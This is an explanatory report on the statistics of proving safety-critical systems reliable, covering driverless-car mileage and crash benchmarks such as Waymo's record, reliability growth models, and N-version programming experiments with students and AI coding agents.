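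### Counting crashes instead of deaths

The quickest way to shorten the test is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, part of an April 2016 discussion on the safety engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes. He argued that seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. From the RAND chart, he estimated that 1 million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

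For reported crashes, Kalra and Paddock's figure is 1.6 million miles without a crash. It drops to about 780,000 if the human benchmark includes an estimate of unreported crashes, which doubles the human rate to 382 per 100 million miles. Google's cars had already had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, while human drivers would have about five over that distance at the higher rate. But seven of Google's 11 crashes were too minor to need a report to the state's motor vehicle department, so the comparison depends heavily on what counts as a crash.

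The estimate also depends on how the tester counts collisions between two cars. Such a collision adds one crash to the national total but goes on both cars' records. A driverless fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore appear to have a higher crash rate per mile than the national rate. A fair benchmark has to count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves.

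Crash counts are a poor guide to deaths unless driverless cars have roughly the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers. There were about 174 reported crashes for each death in 2013, but the ratio could be different for driverless cars. A car might have few crashes overall because it almost never bumps into anything while parking, yet very occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at high speed and kill them.

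Injuries are a reasonable compromise, since they are closer to what people care about and still fairly common. By the exact Poisson test, a fleet with an 80% lower injury rate could show it is safer than human drivers in about 8 million miles, or four and a half months for the 100 cars. In 2016, Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. She was clearly right about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.1 deaths over that distance, but whether she was right about injuries depends on how much safer the cars are.

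### Matching the conditions

Thomas (2016) replied to Bishop that the million miles must be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of the human fleet. Suppose the cars operate only in places and weather where the human death rate is half the national average. Driving 275 million miles without a death would then show only that their death rate is no more than twice that of local human drivers. Showing that they match the local human rate would take 550 million miles without a death.

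Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has worked on better benchmarks. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) uses police-reported crashes and mileage data from several American cities to calculate separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, by crash severity and type. Waymo also recommends that researchers use human data from the same places and period as the fleet's. These steps make the comparison fairer, but dividing the data by road or crash type leaves fewer events in each category. A company that chooses the benchmark after seeing its own results can also pick one that makes its cars look safer. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, gives the examples of counting only crashes that were mostly the car's fault, or only those that led to a paid insurance claim.

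### Other ways to shorten the test

Kalra and Paddock mention that if society accepted cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers, the tester could run a non-inferiority test. This test only has to show that the cars are not worse by more than an agreed margin. If the margin is 10% and the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, putting 1.1*H* in place of *H* in their formula reduces the distance from 11.3 billion miles to 5 billion, which would still take 100 cars 230 years to drive. If automated cars did all American driving and were 10% worse than human drivers, about 3,300 more people would die each year at the 2013 rate.

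A bigger fleet would help more. In the same 2025 discussion as Koopman, software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Driverless taxi fleets have grown well beyond 100 cars.

Strigini (2025) replied that Jones was answering a different question from Kalra and Paddock's. They asked whether test driving could justify allowing the cars onto the roads in large numbers, but a test with 100,000 cars already puts large numbers on the roads. Aviation regulators face the same problem with every new aircraft type. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die during Jones's 8.8 billion miles.

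Strigini mentions another RAND report, which favoured introducing the cars early, despite the difficulty of proving them safe, so that roads become much safer sooner. This would transfer risk from future road users to present ones, which he considers an ethical question as well as a statistical one. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

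Strigini objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, although nobody would build one without taking many precautions. He and his colleagues included prior evidence in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In their example, the minimum test distance drops from 275 million miles to 69 million, but the required distance becomes much longer than RAND's if people die during the test.

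### A changing car and a changing benchmark

All these distances are calculated for a car that stays the same throughout the test. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that developers will improve their cars over the years of testing, and that this may increase the miles required. Koopman thinks the paper is dated, partly because the software may change every week and the surroundings keep changing. He also argues that a low average death rate is not enough if the cars drive negligently or shift risk onto particular groups.

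Ladkin (2025) found neither the questions nor the calculations dated, though he was disappointed that the paper doesn't cite Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who had made similar arguments more than 20 years earlier. Ladkin's and Koopman's positions are compatible, because Koopman's objections are reasons to trust a given number of test miles less, not reasons to think fewer would be enough.

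The human death rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, gives rates of 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports the agency's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. Using 1.10 lowers the floor slightly, to 272 million miles, and using 1.02 raises it to 294 million.

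Small errors in the benchmark matter more when the improvement is small. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, put the rate for the same six months of 2026 at 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. A fleet with a rate of 1.02 would be 9% safer than human drivers by the Council's figure and no safer by the regulator's. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly in their formulas, and they say that allowing for uncertainty about it would require still more miles. If a fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, even 215 billion miles would not show that it was safer until people agreed on the human death rate.

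## Records of deployed fleets

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night for 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is enough to learn a good deal about injuries, but not quite enough to show that fewer people die than with human drivers. How close it comes depends on how deaths are counted.

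### Waymo's own figures

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The company's data page also gives each reduction as a number of crashes, so it is possible to work back to the approximate counts:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
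|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method to these counts, treating the human rate as known. Chance cannot explain differences this large, so any serious doubt must be about whether the two rates measure the same thing.

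For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%.

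The method has been peer reviewed. Waymo (2025) summarises a paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The 2026 figures come from the same method applied to nearly five times the distance.

Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to hurt, an advantage that has little to do with how they drive. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for injuries in general, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the empty seats contribute to the drop.

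### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared all crashes serious enough to be reported to the police, including those without injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supported the work. The paper was still a preprint in July 2026.

The researchers' main problem was that companies had to report far more incidents than human drivers do. During the study period, from July 2021 to December 2024, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact, and one company reported a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, the researchers had 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car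 had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name.

This is a subjective test. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes, which works against the driverless cars. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest.

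Of the 736 crashes, 159 passed the test, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The driverless rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. But Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84% below the human benchmark.

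Both studies count crashes regardless of fault, and other drivers seem to have caused most of them. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, so they are not neutral, but a rear-end collision at a red light is hard to describe wrongly.

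A car that is hit by another can still have contributed to the crash, for example by braking without good reason. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven vehicles, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

### Which human drivers

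The two studies agree that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but their human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its taxis drive most.

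The estimated reduction depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo's current rate in the Bay Area is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one. The second comparison is rough because the years and the definitions of an injury differ, and Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for where its cars drive. The interval of 79% to 85% covers only chance variation in the number of crashes, not the choice of benchmark, so a reader could easily overestimate how precisely the reduction is known.

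Both benchmarks also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, which makes them the right comparison for predicting what happens if driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic. Beating them doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

### Deaths over 271 million miles

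At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes during the period. The first happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes it as the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless vehicle.

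The second happened in September 2025 in Tempe, near Phoenix. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour as it slowed to turn right and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit it from behind, and another car then hit the motorcycle. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes a former Waymo adviser who thought the company was "apparently not at fault".

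So the count could be zero, if only deaths caused by the Waymo matter, or two, if every fatal crash involving one does. It could also be one, since someone might leave out the Tempe crash on the grounds that the second car did the fatal damage. The multipliers for zero, one and two failures give these upper bounds:

| Events counted | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
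| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |

None of these bounds is below the benchmark of 1.09. Even with no deaths, the bound would be slightly too high, because the record is slightly shorter than the required minimum of 275 million miles. With one death, the bound is 60% above the benchmark. The record therefore cannot yet rule out that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, though it doesn't show that they are.

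But a fatal collision between two cars goes on both cars' records, so 1.09 is the wrong benchmark for counting how many fatal crashes a fleet's cars were in. A fairer benchmark comes from Teoh and colleagues, who found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in the same urban areas, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

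Two crashes is fewer than six, but the difference falls just short of the usual standard of proof. Average human drivers would have two or fewer such crashes about 6% of the time, and the upper bound of 2.32 is slightly above the benchmark of 2.2. If only one crash counted, the upper bound would be 1.75, well below 2.2. The IIHS rate is also approximate here, because it reflects where people drove between 2021 and 2024 rather than where Waymo has driven since.

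Counting by fault has the opposite problem. An analyst who excludes crashes that other people caused from Waymo's record has to do the same for human drivers. The national rate of 1.09 would be about the right benchmark if exactly one driver were to blame for every death. Pedestrians and cyclists cause some fatal crashes, so the fair benchmark is lower, which makes Waymo's count of zero a little less impressive.

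Fatal crashes are also a better statistical unit than deaths, even if deaths are what people care about. The Poisson calculation assumes independent events, and when one collision kills four people, those four deaths are not independent. Counting crashes treats the collision as one event.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not establish a similar reduction in deaths. That would follow only if the same proportion of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. The proportion is about one in ten for human drivers, but it is two in three for Waymo if its three serious crashes include the two fatal ones, as its definition suggests they should. Three crashes are too few to show whether the proportions really differ.

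More driving will help, though perhaps not quickly. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026, or about 14 million a month. At that pace, Waymo would take another year to reach the 435 million miles needed to beat the 1.09 benchmark with one death, and nearly two years to reach the 578 million needed with two. Both estimates assume no further deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported in August that a car in Dallas had struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. That crash happened after Waymo's data ended and outside the five areas they cover, but a large fleet will inevitably be involved in more crashes of this kind.

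### What one total hides

The 271 million miles include every software version that Waymo has run without a driver, but all of these calculations treat them as a test of one car. Waymo defends combining the versions by arguing that splitting up the miles would leave too few crashes in each group for useful statistics, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Researchers have long pooled data in this way to study features such as automatic emergency braking, and pooling is a reasonable way to measure what the company's cars have done so far.

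A fleet's pooled record is a poor way to assess the next version. Suppose the whole fleet ran a new release for a month and drove 14 million miles without a death. On those miles alone, the 95% upper bound would be about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the human rate. Supporting a stronger claim would require using evidence from earlier versions, along with a formal argument about how similar the versions are. Waymo approves new software using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, rather than the pooled record.

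Pooling also hides how little is known about some places. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so having none is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo added Atlanta to the comparison only after driving further there. Waymo (2025) had left out both Atlanta and Mountain View because of their limited mileage.

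New cities will have even shorter records. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun supervised driving in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Denver gets snow, but the five areas in Waymo's data get no appreciable snow, so more miles in a city like Phoenix will provide almost no evidence about how the taxis drive in it.

Waymo also leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them, although it is expanding its freeway service. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how, in October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell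 more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count even if it had happened on an ordinary street. Waymo includes only crashes in which something hits its car, because police data usually leave out vehicles that weren't hit. The rule nominally treats Waymo and human drivers alike. However, driverless cars have an unusual tendency to stop in awkward places when their software can't determine how to proceed, and the rule will miss some of the harm this causes to other people.

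The federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025, when the thresholds for property damage moved closer to those for police reports. A later fall in total reported crashes could simply be due to companies no longer reporting minor scrapes. Injury and airbag crashes must still be reported, so their counts are more reliable for comparisons over time.

The largest gap in the records is that no national rule requires companies to report how far their vehicles drive, although California has its own mileage reporting rules. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or nothing, so it is hard for outsiders to calculate comparable crash rates for them. Waymo's good results are not evidence about its competitors' safety.

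### What regulators do with the record

Some American states, including California, require a company to get permits before it runs driverless taxis. The federal government does not approve automated driving systems in advance, so NHTSA relies heavily on evidence from systems already on the road. Its 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Teoh and colleagues note that the agency mainly wanted to find defects and order recalls, which helps explain why its database is awkward for calculating crash rates. They want the database to include monthly mileage by location, a single record for each crash and the standard police scale for injuries.

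A regulator can find a defect without a precise crash rate. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* describes an investigation that NHTSA opened after one collision in January 2026, in which a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica and suffered minor injuries. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school area. Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars five months later, after a few incidents with an obvious common cause in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

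Relying on fleet records works only if companies report honestly. In October 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Its failure to report the crash fully led to a consent order with NHTSA.

Britain and the United Nations combine approval before release with monitoring afterwards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter benchmark than the American average. Once the scheme is fully in force, the government will have to monitor the vehicles' performance against those principles and publish a report each year, and it will be able to suspend or withdraw authorisations.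 UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety incidents in service and report critical ones to the approval authority. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has since drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, which add a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

Monitoring catches a large rise in crashes much more easily than a rare fault. If a bad update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as average human drivers, they would have about 53 injury crashes a month instead of nine, and the company would notice within days. A rarer fault could leave the number of ordinary crashes almost unchanged. If it killed one person every 50 million miles, it would add a death about every three and a half months, and investigators would have to recognise the pattern from the first one or two deaths.

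## Experiments on debugging and on redundant software

Road tests and fleet records count a system's failures in operation without using any knowledge of how the system works inside. Engineers have long hoped that using what they know about the software would reduce the testing they need. They have tried to predict a program's reliability from its history of bug fixes, and to build a very reliable system from several ordinary programs that vote on the answer. Experiments help explain why the 1993 papers rejected both ideas.

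### Extrapolating from bug fixes

When a program fails in testing, someone fixes the bug and testing resumes. If failures become rarer in a regular way, a statistician can fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the record and estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix, without testing that version from scratch. Littlewood and Strigini think these models often work for modest reliability targets, provided the tests resemble real use and the analyst checks each model's past predictions against what happened next.

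To see whether the method could reach 10⁻⁹, Butler and Finelli used data from Nagel and Skrivan, who had debugged six programs and measured how often each one failed along the way. For program A1, the results were:

| Stage of debugging | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9803 |
| 2 | 0.1068 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. On this line, the failure probability falls by a factor of about four with each fix. Their flight computer needs a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If this trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to get there. The last bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the number of bugs ranges from 9 to 58 and the wait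 for the last one from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Extrapolation cuts the wait for A1 only to about a third of the 1.14 million years it would take to see one failure of a program that already met the target. The wait is still long because engineers can't fix a bug until they have seen it, and just before the final fix the program is already close to the target. On a straight-line model, the saving can't exceed the improvement from a single fix.

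The line also gives an optimistic forecast for A1, because most of the improvement came in the first two steps. After that, each fix removed only about a third of the remaining failure probability. A line through the last four points reaches the target after about 68 bugs, and the last of those would take more than a million years to appear. Six points are too few to show which line the program would have followed.

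Very low failure rates are easier to demonstrate for slower systems, but doing so is still impractical. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system that receives one input a minute and has a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Based on A1's line, engineers would have to remove 17 bugs to reach that target. Even if tests ran a thousand times faster than real use, the last bug would take 42 years to appear.

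### Why the last bugs take so long

Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a command and control system. As the failures accumulated, they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next one:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
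| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Even if the ratio in the last column stopped rising at 70, reaching a mean time to failure of a billion hours would take 70 billion hours of debugging.

The returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The ones that remain are rarely triggered, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's finding that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution. If those errors were catastrophic, a single such fault would contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, 23 times the aviation target. A program with a hundred such faults would fail about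 every 50 years, and fixing one would lower its failure rate by just 1%.

Even these estimates assume that the fixes work. Most growth models treat every repair as perfect, or average out the setbacks, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no serious attempt to model repairs that introduce new faults.

### The arithmetic of voting

The success of spare hardware suggested using several separately written programs to defend against design faults. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a paper on a NASA experiment, explains that the value of this approach depends on how far those faults cause independent failures.

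In N-version programming, N teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter selects the majority answer. Simpler systems use two versions and react when their outputs differ. By the mid-1980s, the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two versions and disconnected if the outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used two versions to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red if the results differed.

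The appeal is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each of three versions fails on a given run with probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail together is

*P* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3*p*²

Butler and Finelli work through a case in which *p* is 10⁻⁶ and the program runs once a second. The majority is then wrong with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A tester could establish 10⁻⁶ for each version with 3 million runs without a failure, which take five weeks. Confirming the hourly figure by testing the whole system would take about 32,000 years.

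Butler and Finelli say that without independence, the system's failure probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Their upper figure is the chance that at least one version fails. The true maximum is half that, 5.4 × 10⁻³, because a wrong majority requires two versions to fail at once. If all three versions failed on exactly the same inputs, the system would fail as often as a single version, with a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour. That is more than 300,000 times the figure for independent failures, and testing the versions separately would not reveal the difference.

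### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program that uses radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student. It then ran on a million more random inputs, and the researchers recorded a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

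Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But 1,255 inputs made two or more programs fail, and two of those made eight fail. If failures were independent, the expected number of inputs with multiple failures would be 127, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

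Voting still helped. According to the researchers' later figures, the average group of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, so voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Some students who had to check whether three points lay on a straight line remembered only one of the two ways this can happen. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases. Each of those four failed between 71 and 206 times for this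 reason, but two or more of them failed together on only eight of those inputs. Counting shared mistakes is therefore a poor way to predict how often programs will fail together.

### The critics and the reply

The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming. He and several of his former students said that Knight and Leveson had measured a "casual programming process" rather than N-version programming done properly. They objected that Knight and Leveson's programmers were students working alone on a class project with no prescribed method, that the programs were short, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In UCLA's own experiment, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

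In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, not coincident failures, and had not published a test of independence. They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programming teams less room to differ. Their strongest evidence was NASA's experiment, which produced 20 programs at four universities by a method close to UCLA's. The NASA team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

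This answers the claim that a more disciplined process would make failures independent. It doesn't show that discipline makes no difference, and Knight and Leveson agreed that nobody had run a controlled comparison. They had also said from the start that their result applied to one small problem and might not extend to others.

The UCLA experiment gives slight evidence that the problem may get worse as programs improve. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing catches individual slips and misses the misunderstandings that many programmers share. If so, programs that have passed a lot of testing would be the least likely to fail independently.

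### The same experiment with AI programmers

The method has been rare because writing many versions of a program was expensive, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used them to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, trying 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. The programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

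Most of the coincident failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three and found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, which is fair for ordinary software. However, all the failures came from about a third of the groups. These 5,452 groups failed on about 416 inputs each on average, and the worst failed on 419. Voting removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made but did almost nothing about the mistake that programs shared.

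### Hard inputs

Programs written independently can still fail on the same input, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

Eckhardt and Lee turned this into a formula in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of θ², and

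average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on any hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in ten thousand.

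Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% if the same model wrote all five. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Part of this increase arose because the overlap score rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. After allowing for this, the correlation between two programs' failures was still higher on edge cases, at roughly 0.77 compared with 0.68.

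The formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for every team, but Littlewood and Miller later extended it to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is a reason to back up a computerised reactor protection system with different technology, or a learned policy with a monitor that works in another way. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, changing only the programming language or the AI company did not bring joint failures below the rate expected under independence.

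### Why no experiment can confirm independence

Butler and Finelli explain why, for ultra-reliable systems, an engineer cannot choose very different methods for the versions and then confirm by experiment that their failures are independent. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. If the engineer tests the system for 100 years, there is about a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failure. Assuming independence would then give a calculated failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, less than 1/300 of the true rate.

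A voting system fails at least as often as any two of its versions fail together, so a system failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires every pair's joint failure rate to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour too. Measuring that joint rate takes as long as testing the whole system. An experiment can produce enough coincident failures to analyse only if the voted system is fairly unreliable. Knight and Leveson could refute independence because their programs failed often enough. If they had found no excess of coincident failures, they would have shown only that independence was a good approximation at that level of reliability.

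A more realistic formula for coincident failures could replace the assumption of independence, but researchers would still have to check it at very low failure rates on many different sets of programs. Each set would need more than 100,000 years of testing.

### Mobileye's redundant sensors

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at the self-driving and driver-assistance company Mobileye, use the same multiplication in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to argue that the company can avoid billions of hours of test driving. They want dangerous sensing errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. They calculate that if the car makes such an error only when separate sensing subsystems fail together, about 10⁵ examples would be enough to validate each subsystem, instead of 10⁹.

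They allow two subsystems to fail together up to *c* times as often as independence predicts, so if each fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability at most *cp*². If *p* is 10⁻⁵ and *c* is no more than 10, this is at most 10⁻⁹.

That allowance is smaller than it looks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* gives the probability that two equally reliable subsystems fail together as approximately

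ρ*p* + *p*²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Dividing by *p*² shows that *c* is about 1 + ρ/*p*. To keep *c* below 10, the correlation has to be less than 0.0001. With a correlation of just 0.01, *c* would be about 1,000, and the subsystems would fail together about 100 times as often as the target allows. Improving the subsystems makes the condition stricter, because a smaller *p* requires a smaller ρ. Knight and Leveson's groups of three failed nearly 40 times as often as independence predicted, and those programs were far less reliable than Mobileye's subsystems need to be.

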